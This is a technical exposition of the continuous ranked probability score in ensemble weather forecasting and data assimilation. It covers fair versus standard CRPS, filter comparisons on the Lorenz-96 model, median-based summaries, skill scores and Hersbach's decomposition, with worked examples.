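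The apparent gain also disappeared in larger ensembles. Roberts scored the forecasts as anomalies, meaning departures from the normal temperature for the place and season. On nine-member forecasts from 288 start dates, the ensemble transformer seemed to improve weeks 2 to 6 significantly. On 100-member forecasts from 24 start dates, its anomalies scored worse than the uncorrected ones. Twenty-four dates is a small sample, but the change is in the direction the idealised example predicts. The trajectory transformer's effect was about the same with 9 members as with 100. It came mostly from removing systematic temperature biases, and the transformer slightly worsened the anomalies in week 1. Roberts presents it as a proof of concept and advises checking reliability separately when reporting a CRPS for post-processed ensembles.

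### Choosing a version

The standard CRPS scores the forecast that users receive. Someone who gets ten members has to decide based on those ten, which is why scoringrules uses the standard version by default. Its documentation also notes a drawback of treating the ten members as the whole forecast, since this gives zero probability to any outcome above the highest member.

The fair CRPS measures the quality of the distribution from which the members are drawn. This helps a developer who can run only ten members per test, but plans to issue fifty in operation, to judge whether a change to the model improves that distribution. The standard CRPS would also include a penalty for having only ten members. If the members are independent, adding the average distance between different members, divided by $2m$, to the fair CRPS gives an estimate of the average standard score for $m$ members from the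 same distribution. The five wind speeds have a fair score of 0.50 and an average distance of 3.8, so the estimate for fifty members is 0.50 + 3.8/100 = 0.538. An estimate from one day is very rough, so evaluators would average both quantities over many days.

In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) trained Google's global forecasting model on the fair CRPS but evaluated it with the standard CRPS. They give two reasons for using the standard version. The 64 ensemble members come from two separately trained copies of the model, so they are not independent draws from one distribution. The standard version also better reflects the forecasts that users get.

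The dependence probably matters little at this size. If each copy supplies 32 members, 49.2 percent of the pairs of different members come from the same copy, compared with 50 percent for independent draws from the combined distribution. For the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, Rasp and colleagues had only 48 of the 51 members and used the fair CRPS instead of the standard one. This slightly favours the physics-based ensemble, because a well-calibrated set of 64 members has a standard score about 1.6 percent higher than its fair score.

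*Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026) handles the same problem differently. It tests AI models that fill gaps in magnetic measurements, using a version of the fair CRPS that scores many quantities together. The 117 ensemble members came from three separate fits of the model, 39 from each. The paper scores each fit's members as a separate ensemble and then averages the scores, so no pair mixes members from two fits.

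Cheon (2026), in *Sonny-ENS*, used the fair CRPS to compare 51 members pooled from three networks with ensembles of other sizes. The main result is a skill score, in percent, against a reference ensemble. The largest change from switching to the standard CRPS was 0.56 percentage points, against a 64-member ensemble. The size penalties nearly cancel in the comparison with the European Centre's 50 members, and the 2022 skill score was 8.3 percent with either version. The benchmark archive holds only fair scores for the reference ensembles, so Cheon had to estimate their spread terms. More extreme assumptions about those terms change some results by up to about 0.7 points.

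The choice between the fair and standard CRPS matters more for the smaller version of the same system, which pools 18 members. Its fair CRPS in 2020 was 3.3 percent better than that of the European Centre's 50-member ensemble. If both ensembles are well calibrated, the standard CRPS is 5.6 percent higher than the fair CRPS for 18 members and 2 percent higher for 50, which would eliminate the lead.

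## Filters tested on simulated systems

A filter is an algorithm that updates an ensemble with each new observation. Nobody knows the true state of the real atmosphere, so developers test filters on a simulated one. They run a model once and treat the result as the truth, then add random errors to it to make artificial observations. The filter receives these observations but not the truth. Each cycle produces a forecast ensemble and an analysis ensemble, and the developers score both against the simulated state.

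Such an experiment meets, at least approximately, the conditions under which the exact posterior has the best average score. The truth comes from the same model that the filter uses, the observation errors have the stated distribution, and an average over thousands of cycles replaces an average over possible truths.

Suppose a temperature changes between cycles by a normal step with variance 1, and a thermometer with error variance 1 reads it in each cycle. If an exact filter has analysis variance $A$, its next forecast variance is $A+1$, and the next reading reduces the variance to $(A+1)/(A+2)$. After many cycles the analysis variance settles where $A=(A+1)/(A+2)$, so $A=0.618$ and the forecast variance is 1.618. The filter then averages a CRPS of 0.444 for the analysis and 0.718 for the forecast (computed). In the earlier example, a hundred readings of one fixed temperature brought the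 minimum close to zero, but here the minimum for the analysis stays at 0.444 however many readings the filter has used, because the temperature keeps changing.

### Five filters on the Lorenz-96 model

Grooms (2021) ran an experiment of this kind in *A comparison of nonlinear extensions to the ensemble Kalman filter*. When introducing the CRPS, Grooms notes that the best possible score is zero but warns that "the true Bayesian posterior does not have a CRPS of 0".

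Not every paper on filters warns that the true posterior does not score zero. Robinson, Grooms and Kleiber (2017), in *Improving particle filter performance by smoothing observations*, wrote that "a score of zero is perfect", which is true of a single forecast but doesn't indicate what a perfect filter would average. *Improving Ensemble Filters with Flow Matching* (2026) describes the score as minimised only when the ensemble's distribution matches the true one, which is correct for the expected score but not for a single cycle.

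Grooms used the Lorenz-96 model, a standard test system with 40 variables arranged in a circle:

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt}=-x_{k-1}(x_{k-2}-x_{k+1})-x_k+8$$

The product term couples each variable to its neighbours, the next term damps it, and the constant 8 drives the system. The model is chaotic, so small errors in the state grow. Grooms let a random starting state settle, then recorded the truth every 0.05 time units (about six hours of weather) for 5,500 cycles. Each ensemble started as the truth plus standard normal noise, an advantage real forecasters don't have because they don't know the truth. The summaries cover only the last 5,000 cycles, which should remove most of its effect.

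Grooms tested three observing systems, each of which observes all 40 variables in every cycle with standard normal noise $\varepsilon$:

- Linear observations are the state plus noise, $y=x+\varepsilon$.
- Logit-normal observations squeeze the state into the range from 0 to 1, $y=1/(1+\exp(0.5(x-2.5)+\varepsilon))$.
- Log-normal observations are $y=\exp(0.5\,|x-2.5|+\varepsilon)$. They depend only on the distance of $x$ from 2.5, so a reading fits one state on each side of 2.5 equally well.

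The first of the five filters, the ensemble Kalman filter, simulates an observation for each member, then moves the member in proportion to the difference between the real observation and the simulated one. The proportion comes from the ensemble's covariances, and the update is correct only if state and observation are jointly normal. Even then, *Reinforcement Learning, Optimal Control, and Bayesian Filtering in Data Assimilation* (2026) points out that a finite ensemble generally does not reproduce the exact posterior, although the standard version converges to it as the ensemble grows.

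Two more filters, GA-PL and GA-KDE, transform each variable so that its own distribution is normal, apply the Kalman update, and transform back. They differ in how they estimate the transformation.

The rank histogram filter (RHF) updates one observed variable at a time. It sorts the ensemble members, gives each gap between neighbours and each outer tail the same probability, and multiplies the resulting density by the likelihood of the observation. Each member then moves to the quantile of the new distribution that it held in the old one, and the filter adjusts the other variables by linear regression. The improved version, iRHF, uses a smoother estimate of the density.

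Every filter also needs its inflation and localisation tuned. Inflation widens the ensemble before each update, and localisation limits how far an observation's influence reaches. Grooms tried 90 combinations of the two for each filter and reported the one with the lowest root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the analysis mean. The table gives the CRPS for ensembles of 120 members, with the forecast first and the analysis second.

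| Filter | Linear | Logit-normal | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.23 / 0.21 | 3.64 / 3.64 |
| GA-PL | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| GA-KDE | 0.11 / 0.10 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.29 |
| RHF | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| iRHF | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.17 / 0.15 |

With linear observations, the RHF has an analysis CRPS of 0.06, and its analysis RMSE and spread are both 0.17. The instruments have an error of 1, so the analysis is about six times as accurate as a single reading. Most of this accuracy comes from earlier readings, whose information the model carries forward. The forecast already has an RMSE of 0.19, so one new reading adds little, and the forecast and analysis scores are close.

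Because this problem is nearly normal, Grooms attributes the two rank histogram filters' advantage over the Kalman filter mainly to their lower sensitivity to sampling error. The rank histogram filters needed less inflation and less localisation.

With log-normal observations, the Kalman filter diverged at nearly all settings. At the few where it did not, the ensemble's spread had shrunk to almost nothing, and the observations had no effect on the filter. When all members are identical, the CRPS equals their absolute error, so the score of 3.64 is the typical error of what is effectively a single model run without data.

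The two transformed filters avoid this failure. GA-PL's spread of 0.59 is too narrow for its RMSE of 0.83, and GA-KDE's spread of 0.80 is slightly too wide for its RMSE of 0.72. Their analysis CRPS values are still close, at 0.31 and 0.29, which again shows how little the CRPS depends on the spread.

We can't tell from these numbers how close the best filters came to the exact posterior. Grooms tried to compute it with a particle filter, which weights each model run by how well it fits the observations and converges to the exact posterior as the number of runs grows. With 307,200 runs, its estimates were still much worse than those of the other methods with 120. The minimum expected score for this experiment is therefore unknown.

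### Means and medians

Grooms states that the reported RMSE values are medians over cycles but does not say how the CRPS values were summarised. Judging by their size, they also appear to be medians. A forecaster who states the correct normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a mean score of $0.564\,\sigma$ and a median score of $0.409\,\sigma$. The next table multiplies the analysis spread of the RHF by each factor (computed).

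| Observations | Analysis spread | Mean score if exact | Median score if exact | Reported CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.17 | 0.096 | 0.070 | 0.06 |
| Logit-normal | 0.36 | 0.203 | 0.147 | 0.14 |
| Log-normal | 0.39 | 0.220 | 0.159 | 0.15 |

The reported values lie just below the medians and far below the means. If they were means, the filter would score well below the minimum implied by its own spread. The collapsed Kalman filter's score is also consistent with a median. Its CRPS is 0.70 times its RMSE, and for normally distributed errors the median absolute error is 0.67 times the RMSE, while the mean absolute error is 0.80 times.

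This matters because propriety concerns expected scores, and a median can favour the wrong forecast. Let the truth be standard normal and let the forecaster state a normal distribution centred at 0. The score rises with the distance of the outcome from 0, and half of all outcomes fall within 0.674 of it, so the median score is the score at that distance. For an outcome one unit from the centre, the best standard deviation to state was 1.20. For 0.674 it is 0.674 × 1.20 = 0.81. A forecaster who wants a low median should therefore state a distribution about a fifth too narrow (computed):

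| Stated standard deviation | Median CRPS | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the truth) | 0.409 | 0.564 |
| 0.8 | 0.401 | 0.570 |

The difference of 0.008 is small but measurable in a long simulation, and a developer who tuned inflation to minimize the median CRPS would end up with overconfident ensembles.

Medians also hide rare failures. Suppose that a filter gives the correct distribution, with a standard deviation of 1, in 90 percent of cycles and loses track of the truth in the other 10 percent, where it scores 10. Its mean CRPS is 1.51. Its median is 0.456, and would still be 0.456 if the bad cycles scored 1,000 each (computed). For this reason, Robinson and Grooms (2020), in *A hybrid particle-ensemble Kalman filter for problems with medium nonlinearity*, tuned their filters on the mean analysis CRPS rather than the median.

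Other papers combine runs that track the truth with runs that lose it. *Robust Ensemble Kalman Filtering Under Observation Noise Misspecification* (2026) averages the CRPS over the cycles of each run and then takes the median over all repeated runs. A filter could fail in almost half of its runs without the median reflecting how badly.

### Estimating the minimum from the spread

For a single normal distribution, the minimum expected score is exactly the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt\pi$. Dividing the spread reported in filter papers by $\sqrt\pi$ gives only an estimate, because that spread combines many variables as a root mean square, while the minimum depends on the plain average of their standard deviations.

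Suppose half of the variables have a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 and the other half 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the minimum expected CRPS is 0.113. Using the root-mean-square spread of 0.224 instead would give 0.126. The spread also overestimates the median score, giving about 0.091 when the true value is about 0.079 (computed). This may be why the reported values in the RHF table fall slightly below the medians estimated from the spread.

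The minimum also depends on the shape of the posterior. It is at most 0.577 standard deviations for any distribution, and the average standard deviation never exceeds the root mean square, so the minimum for a filter whose distributions are correct is at most 0.577 times its spread. Spread divided by $\sqrt\pi$ is only about 2 percent below this limit. As an estimate of the minimum, it can therefore be much too high if the spread varies widely or the distributions are far from normal, but it is at most about 2 percent too low.

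Calculating the minimum CRPS from a filter's spread assumes that the filter's stated distributions are correct, but the spread comes from the same approximations as the filter's errors. With linear observations, the calculated minimum is 0.130 for the ensemble Kalman filter and 0.096 for the RHF, although the truth is the same. With log-normal observations, the Kalman filter has zero spread, so its calculated minimum is also zero, but its CRPS is the worst in the experiment.

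### Six days between observations

Robinson and Grooms studied a harder case, in which the forecast distribution is far from normal but precise observations make the posterior nearly normal. Their version of Lorenz-96 has 5,248 variables, with fast small-scale waves on top of the slow ones. They observed every fourth point every 1.2 time units (six days), with an error variance of 0.5.

They compared an ensemble square root filter, a relative of the Kalman filter that needs no simulated observation errors, with two hybrids. The hybrids first use a particle filter to assimilate the likelihood raised to a small power $\alpha$, then use the square root filter to assimilate the rest, the likelihood raised to $1-\alpha$. The particle step should bring the ensemble closer to normal, which helps because the square root filter relies on normality. One hybrid also blurs the observations in the particle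 step so that the step ignores small-scale differences. The table shows mean CRPS over the last 1,400 cycles and eight sets of starting conditions.

| Filter | Members | Analysis CRPS | Forecast CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root filter | 400 | 0.115 | 0.548 |
| Hybrid | 400 | 0.125 | 0.554 |
| Hybrid with blurring | 400 | 0.111 | 0.533 |
| Square root filter | 1,200 | 0.112 | 0.539 |
| Hybrid | 1,200 | 0.115 | 0.530 |
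| Hybrid with blurring | 1,200 | 0.106 | 0.500 |

The forecast scores are four to five times the analysis scores, compared with a ratio of little more than 1 in the experiment by Grooms. Errors here have six days to grow between updates instead of six hours, so the ratio reflects the test's design at least as much as the filters.

Robinson and Grooms attribute the ordinary hybrid's weaker result with 400 members to three bad runs out of eight, whose analysis CRPS they give as "above 1.4". That is probably a misprint for 0.14, because three runs that high would put the average of all eight above 0.5.

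All three filters were overconfident. With 400 members, the square root filter had an analysis RMSE of 0.296, about 50 percent larger than its spread, which puts the spread near 0.197. The filter's score of 0.115 is only coincidentally within 4 percent of 0.111, the minimum obtained by dividing this spread by $\sqrt\pi$. If the errors were normal and equally large everywhere, this RMSE and spread would give a CRPS of 0.173 (computed). The lower score suggests that large errors occur at only a few places and times. The small-scale waves in this model flare up locally, which would produce that pattern.

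Widening the ensembles would have brought the spread closer to the error, but it would also have made both the RMSE and the CRPS worse. This can happen even though the CRPS is a proper score, because inflation multiplies the deviations of all members in every cycle, which also changes how much weight the filter gives to the next observations, and it cannot turn an approximate posterior into the exact one. Robinson and Grooms say it is unclear how close the hybrids are to the true Bayesian posterior.

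### A test with the truth held fixed

The same paper includes a two-variable problem in which a large particle filter can approximate the posterior. The prior comes from one step of the Hénon map, a simple chaotic system, applied to two independent standard normal variables $U_0$ and $V_0$:

$$U=1-1.4\,U_0^2+V_0,\qquad V=0.3\,U_0$$

Robinson and Grooms fixed the truth at $U=-4$, $V=0.6$ and drew a new observation 1,000 times, with error variances of 1 for $U$ and 0.01 for $V$. They ran five filters with 100 members each and took the median of each filter's 1,000 scores. They used a particle filter with 10,000 members as the reference for the true posterior.

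With 100 members, the pure particle filter had an effective sample size of about 4, so a few members carried nearly all the weight. The pure square root filter was biased because the prior is far from normal. The three hybrids tested improved the CRPS by more than 50 percent over both pure filters and came close to the reference, although the RMSE values differed by at most 25 percent.

The reference is a sensible target, but it isn't guaranteed to have the best score in this test, because the truth stays fixed, as in the thermometer example with a fixed temperature. The chosen truth is also unusual, since $V=0.6$ requires $U_0=2$, two standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

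The effect is easy to calculate for the reading of $V$ alone. The prior standard deviation of $V$ is 0.3 and the instrument's is 0.1, so the exact update gives the reading a weight of 0.9 and the prior mean of 0 a weight of 0.1. When the true value is always 0.6, the analysis mean is 0.06 too low on average. Its expected CRPS is 0.062, compared with 0.056 for a normal distribution centred on the reading that ignores the prior. In the actual test, the observation of $U$ adds information and changes these numbers, but the prior still shifts the posterior away from the fixed true value. Using medians weakens the guarantee further, so a filter that beat the reference would not necessarily be a better approximation to the posterior.

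### A better score from the wrong posterior

Robinson, Grooms and Kleiber deliberately gave their filter the wrong posterior, which improved its score. They simulated a wave on a circle, using a linear equation with random forcing at 2,048 points. They observed 64 of the points with an error standard deviation of 0.6, compared with a natural variability of about 0.8.

A particle filter easily collapses here, because each observation multiplies the weights by another factor until one particle has almost all the weight. Theory suggests that this problem needs about $10^{26}$ particles, but Robinson and colleagues used 400.

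The remedy was to make the filter assume larger observation errors at small scales than the true ones. Small-scale mismatches then count for less, and the weights stay more even. A parameter $\ell^2$ controls the change. At $\ell^2=0$ the filter assumes independent errors, and at $\ell^2=1$ the number of particles it needs falls to about 8,000. The median CRPS over all points and times was about 0.27 at $\ell^2=0$. Raising $\ell^2$ to 0.3 lowered it to 0.22, and larger values did not improve it further. With 128 observations, where collapse is worse, the median CRPS fell from over 0.29 to under 0.22.

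Because the system is linear and all the errors are normal, the Kalman filter gives the exact posterior. Robinson and colleagues report a median RMSE of 0.32 for it but no CRPS. If the posterior standard deviation is about 0.32 everywhere, the exact posterior would have a mean CRPS of 0.32 × 0.564 = 0.18 and a median of 0.32 × 0.409 = 0.13. The median is the right comparison, and by that measure even the improved filter scores about 1.7 times as high as the exact posterior. This estimate is rough because the posterior is somewhat wider between observing points than at them.

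So the altered posterior beat only a poor approximation of the intended posterior. With 400 particles, the unaltered filter often had only a few left. Its score of 0.27 is not much better than the median score of a single random draw from the exact posterior, which would be 0.954 × 0.32 = 0.31 (computed).

A filter that can't represent the right distribution may score better by representing a slightly wrong one well. In earlier examples, one draw from the true distribution scores 2.00 times the minimum on average, while a full normal distribution with twice the correct standard deviation scores only 1.16 times the minimum. With unlimited particles, no change to the correct error model would improve the filter's expected score.

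The unaltered filter's model was also slightly wrong. It assumed that the simulated errors were independent, but errors at neighbouring observing points had a correlation of about 0.2 (computed from the stated formula).

### Systems with a known posterior

Recent work often begins with a system small or simple enough that the exact posterior is available. Mücke and Sanderse (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Bayesian Data Assimilation with Generative Models*, test methods that turn a generative model of a system's dynamics into a sampler for the posterior. Their first case has two independent variables, each with a prior variance of 1 and an observation error variance of 1. Each variable has a posterior variance of 0.5, so the exact posterior has an expected CRPS of 0.399 per variable (computed).

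Instead of the CRPS, Mücke and Sanderse report the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior, which is zero for a perfect sampler. With 100,000 samples, the full version of their method reached a divergence of about 0.0001. A version that uses less computation by dropping part of the covariance stayed between 0.12 and 0.24. The CRPS would have made this difference hard to see. For a sampler whose only error is a standard deviation 30 percent too large in both variables, the divergence would be about 0.12, but the expected CRPS would be only 2 percent above its minimum (computed).

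For their fluid simulations no exact posterior is available, so Mücke and Sanderse score 64-member ensembles against the simulated truth. In one case, sensors cover 5 percent of a two-dimensional turbulent flow:

| Method | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Their best sampler | 0.173 | 0.087 |
| SDA + SURGE, an earlier generative method | 0.162 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter, 1,000 members | 0.094 | 0.052 |

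The earlier method has a smaller RMSE but a larger CRPS than the paper's sampler because its ensemble collapsed. Its CRPS is 0.70 times its RMSE, close to the 0.80 expected for single-valued forecasts with normal errors. The ratio for the paper's sampler is 0.50.

The score in the last row also gives an upper limit on the unknown minimum, apart from sampling error, because no filter can beat the exact posterior on average. The minimum is therefore probably no higher than 0.052, and the paper's best sampler scores at least two thirds above it. The Kalman filter had the advantage of the true flow equations and 1,000 members, but both methods used the same observations.

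When the posterior has two peaks, a large particle filter can still provide a reference distribution if the system has few variables. *Ensemble generative filtering for sequential data assimilation in dynamical systems* (2026) uses one for the doubling map, a small chaotic system, and measures the distance between the tested filter's distribution and the reference. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) does the same for a similar system and for Lorenz-63, which has three variables. For a linear system, it uses the exact Kalman posterior as the reference. Both papers treat a particle-filter reference as impractical for Lorenz-96, as Grooms found.

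Snow models can have few enough uncertain parameters to use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that draws from the posterior by a long random walk. *Evolving beyond collapse* (Aalstad, Alonso-González and colleagues, 2026) compares several ensemble methods with it. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes tens of thousands of model runs, one after another, while a typical iterative ensemble method takes about 500, mostly in parallel.

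Scores from different filter papers are rarely comparable, even for the same model. *Training-Free Bayesian Filtering with Generative Emulators* (Savary, Rozet and Louppe, 2026) reports a CRPS of 0.98 for its particle filter on Lorenz-63 and 1.10 for an ensemble Kalman filter, with 256 members each. These are fair CRPS values summed over the three variables, so the averages per variable are 0.33 and 0.37. *AECSF* (2026), which presents another ensemble filter, uses the standard CRPS and averages over variables. With 256 members, the fair and standard versions differ little, but summing over the three variables instead of averaging triples the score. In one experiment, *AECSF* also measures the RMSE on a fluid's velocity and the CRPS on its vorticity, so those two scores cannot be compared with each other either.

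## Weather ensembles compared with climatology

Nobody knows the true distribution of tomorrow's weather, or therefore the minimum expected score of a weather forecast. A low average CRPS can come from a good forecast or from weather that is easy to predict, as in the example of the calm and gusty sites. Meteorologists therefore compare the score with that of climatology, the distribution of past values for the same place and time of year. Figures below without a named source are worked examples.

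### A half-predictable day

Suppose each day's temperature differs from its long-term average by $a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A forecaster learns $a$ in advance, but nobody learns $b$ until the day is over.

Climatology is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and its average score is $\sqrt2/\sqrt\pi=0.798$. The exact conditional forecast has mean $a$ and standard deviation 1, and averages 0.564. An overconfident forecaster who states the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 averages 0.610. That last score splits into three parts:

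$$0.610=\underbrace{0.798}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{0.234}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{0.046}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

The uncertainty is climatology's score, which no forecaster can change. The resolution is the improvement available from knowing $a$, which is 0.798 − 0.564 = 0.234. The miscalibration is the divergence between the stated distribution and the exact one, and correcting the spread would remove it.

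Leutbecher and Haiden (2020) give formulas for when forecasts and errors are normal and alike every day. Let $\omega$ be the standard deviation of the outcome, $\varepsilon$ that of the error of the forecast mean, and $C$ the average CRPS. The uncertainty is $\omega/\sqrt\pi$, the resolution is $(\omega-\varepsilon)/\sqrt\pi$, and the miscalibration is $C-\varepsilon/\sqrt\pi$. On the model day, $\omega=\sqrt2$ and $\varepsilon=1$.

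The uncertainty term in this split differs from the minimum expected score, which depends on what a forecaster could know. If a better instrument revealed half of the variance of $b$, the minimum would fall from 0.564 to 0.399, while the uncertainty would stay at 0.798.

### What an average score can show

As with the filters, the average score of any real forecast is, apart from sampling error, an upper limit on the lowest expected score possible with the same information. Differences between forecasts are even more useful, because the entropy in their expected scores cancels when they cover the same days. On the model day, the overconfident forecaster beats climatology by 0.188, which is the difference between their divergences, 0.234 − 0.046. An evaluator can estimate this difference without knowing the true distribution.

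Scoring both forecasters on the same days also removes much of the noise from the comparison. The expected scores of the overconfident forecaster and the exact one differ by 0.046. Their daily scores have standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.40, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of only 0.13. If the days are independent, the expected difference reaches two standard errors after about 32 days when both are scored on the same days, and after about 830 days each when they are scored on separate days.

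Real days are not independent, because weather persists. Leutbecher (2024), in *Ensemble Verification II*, training slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), applies a t-test to the paired differences and allows for their correlation from one day to the next.

Comparing forecasts only on days chosen by their outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. Leutbecher's slides include an example by Sebastian Lerch in which the outcome is standard normal, Alice forecasts that distribution, and Bob forecasts a normal distribution centred at 4. Over 10,000 simulated outcomes, Alice's average CRPS is 0.56 and Bob's is 3.53. But on a day when the outcome is 3.5, Alice scores 2.94 and Bob 0.33 (computed). Someone who checked only the days with the highest outcomes would choose Bob, although he predicts an extreme every day. An evaluator can emphasise extremes and keep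 the score proper by giving more weight to high thresholds in the integral that defines the CRPS.

### Skill scores

A skill score is the share of the largest possible improvement over a reference. A perfect CRPS is zero, so with climatology as the reference

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{average CRPS of the forecast}}{\text{average CRPS of climatology}}$$

The overconfident forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.610/0.798 = 24 percent. The exact forecaster reaches only 29 percent, which is the most the available information allows, so the overconfident one achieves 80 percent of the attainable improvement. A skill of 100 percent would require predicting the outcome with certainty every day, as the "optimal" forecast in Gneiting and Raftery's formula does. For real weather, nobody knows the attainable skill.

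For normal distributions the best attainable skill is $1-\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the share of the outcome's variance that remains unpredictable. This skill is 29 percent when $v$ is one half, 68 percent when $v$ is a tenth, and 90 percent when $v$ is a hundredth. A forecaster can therefore account for most of the day-to-day variation and still have a skill score that looks mediocre.

ECMWF uses the CRPS skill score as one of its principal headline scores and argues that it has a practical meaning for decision-makers. The double integral over thresholds and levels in the first section gives one such meaning. Suppose each user can pay a cost to protect against a loss that occurs if the temperature passes some threshold, and does so when the stated probability exceeds the ratio of cost to loss. If the users' thresholds and cost–loss ratios are spread evenly, half the CRPS is their total extra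 expense, in units of the loss, compared with knowing the outcome. A skill of 24 percent means that the forecast saves them 24 percent of what perfect foresight would save over climatology. Real users are not spread evenly, so a particular user may gain much more or much less.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even if the underlying score is proper. Suppose that a forecaster believes frost has a probability of 0.5 tonight, while climatology gives it 0.1. The Brier score of climatology will be 0.81 if there is frost and 0.01 if there is none. For a stated probability $p$, the expected ratio of the two scores is

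$$0.5\,\frac{(1-p)^2}{0.81}+0.5\,\frac{p^2}{0.01}$$

The expected ratio is lowest at $p=0.012$. A forecaster judged by the skill score for this one night therefore gets the best expected score by stating 1.2 percent instead of 50, because the same error counts 81 times as much on a frost-free night as on a frosty one. The same happens with the CRPS, since dividing by climatology's score gives each day a weight that depends on its outcome, as in Lerch's example.

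The incentive to misstate a probability weakens when the evaluator divides the forecaster's average CRPS over many days by climatology's, because climatology's average barely depends on any single outcome. Gneiting and Raftery report Murphy's 1973 result that the gain from misstating a probability becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. When two forecasters are scored on the same days against the same reference, their skill scores rank them in the same order as their average CRPS values do.

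A poor reference can make a forecast with no skill appear skillful. Suppose two stations have normally distributed temperatures with means of 10 and 14 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A forecaster who knows nothing about the day's weather and issues each station's own climatology has an average CRPS of 0.564 degrees. If an evaluator pools the stations into a single reference climatology, the reference averages 1.283 degrees, so the forecaster appears to have a skill of 56 percent. Leutbecher warns that the same happens when the reference ignores the seasons.

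He also cautions against comparing skill scores from centres that each verify against their own analysis. If they all use the same reference climatology, it scores worst against the analysis that differs most from the data used to build it, so the centre with that analysis has an easier reference to beat.

### Hersbach's decomposition for ensembles

On the model day, the true distribution gave each part of the score directly, but with real data an evaluator has to estimate the parts from the forecasts and outcomes. In 2000, Hersbach published the best-known method for doing this with ensembles.

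Sort the $M$ members on each day. Between member $i$ and member $i+1$, the forecast CDF stands at $p_i=i/M$. Let $\alpha_i$ be the length of the part of that interval that lies below the outcome, and $\beta_i$ the length of the part above it. The squared gap is $p_i^2$ on the first part and $(1-p_i)^2$ on the second, so the day's score is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sum_i\bigl[\alpha_i\,p_i^2+\beta_i\,(1-p_i)^2\bigr]$$

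If the outcome lies outside the ensemble, its full distance from the nearest member adds to the score.

Next, average $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ over all days. Let $g_i$ be the sum of the two averages, which is the average width of the interval, and let $o_i$ be the average of $\beta_i$ divided by $g_i$. Roughly, $o_i$ is how often the outcome fell below the interval, with more weight on days when the interval was wide. Stated probabilities that match the observed frequencies make $o_i$ close to $p_i$. The algebra that split the expected score into divergence and entropy now gives

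$$\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}=\underbrace{\sum_i g_i\,(p_i-o_i)^2}_{\text{reliability}}+\underbrace{\sum_i g_i\,o_i(1-o_i)}_{\text{potential CRPS}}$$

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so a larger value is worse. The potential CRPS is the score the same members would have had if their cumulative probabilities were $o_i$ instead of $p_i$. Subtracting it from the uncertainty gives the resolution.

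On the first day, the wind ensemble has members of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16 metres per second, and the true wind is 11. On the second day, the members are 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12, and the true wind is 7.

| Interval | $p_i$ | Day 1: $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ | Day 2: $\alpha_i$, $\beta_i$ | $g_i$ | $o_i$ | Reliability | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.333 |
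| Members 2 to 3 | 0.4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| Members 3 to 4 | 0.6 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.375 |
| Members 4 to 5 | 0.8 | 0, 4 | 0, 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Total | | | | | | 0.182 | 0.958 |

The total, 1.14, is the average of the two days' scores, 0.88 and 1.40. Two days are far too few to judge calibration, and most of the 0.182 is due to chance.

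Leutbecher points out that the components are not additive, although the CRPS is. In the example, the reliability term is 0.38 for the first day and 0.90 for the second, which average 0.64. A centre can't get the reliability term for a year by averaging twelve monthly values, and has to compute it from the averages of $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ over the year.

The reliability term is closely connected to the rank histogram, a count of how often the outcome falls into each gap between the sorted members. A calibrated ensemble has a flat histogram, apart from chance variation. Unlike the histogram, Hersbach's term also accounts for the widths of the gaps. Hersbach relates the rest of the score to the average spread of the ensemble and to its outliers, the days when the outcome falls outside all the members.

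For a very large ensemble from the overconfident forecaster on the model day, the reliability term exactly matches the 0.046 from the earlier split. The method works there because the forecaster makes the same error every day, but it can fail when the errors differ between days.

### What each decomposition can miss

Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, analyse an example from Candille and Talagrand. A forecaster states a uniform distribution between −1 and 0 on half of the days and between 0 and 1 on the others. Outcomes tend towards −1 on the first kind of day and towards 1 on the second, so both forecasts are wrong. The average score is 1/6, of which 1/30 is miscalibration. Outcomes fall too low within one forecast's range and too high within the other's, but their positions are spread evenly when all days are combined.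 Hersbach's reliability term is therefore zero, even though miscalibration makes up a fifth of the score.

Hersbach's miscalibration term can be zero even for a forecast much worse than climatology. Suppose a two-member ensemble always has members −1/2 and 1/2, and the outcome alternates between −1/6 and 1/6. The ensemble's average score is 1/4, compared with 1/12 for climatology. The miscalibration is zero because, on average, half of the interval between the members lies above the outcome, so the resolution is −1/6. Arnold and colleagues modify the method slightly, which raises the miscalibration to 1/4 in this example. However, their version gives a positive resolution even though the forecast never changes.

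Candille and Talagrand proposed a stricter approach in 2005. The evaluator collects all the days with the same forecast and replaces that forecast with the distribution of outcomes on those days. The resulting improvement in the score is the measure of miscalibration. This is the right definition in theory, but real ensembles almost never repeat exactly. If each forecast occurs only once, the evaluator replaces it with a point mass on the value that occurred. The recalibrated score is then zero, so the entire CRPS counts as miscalibration.

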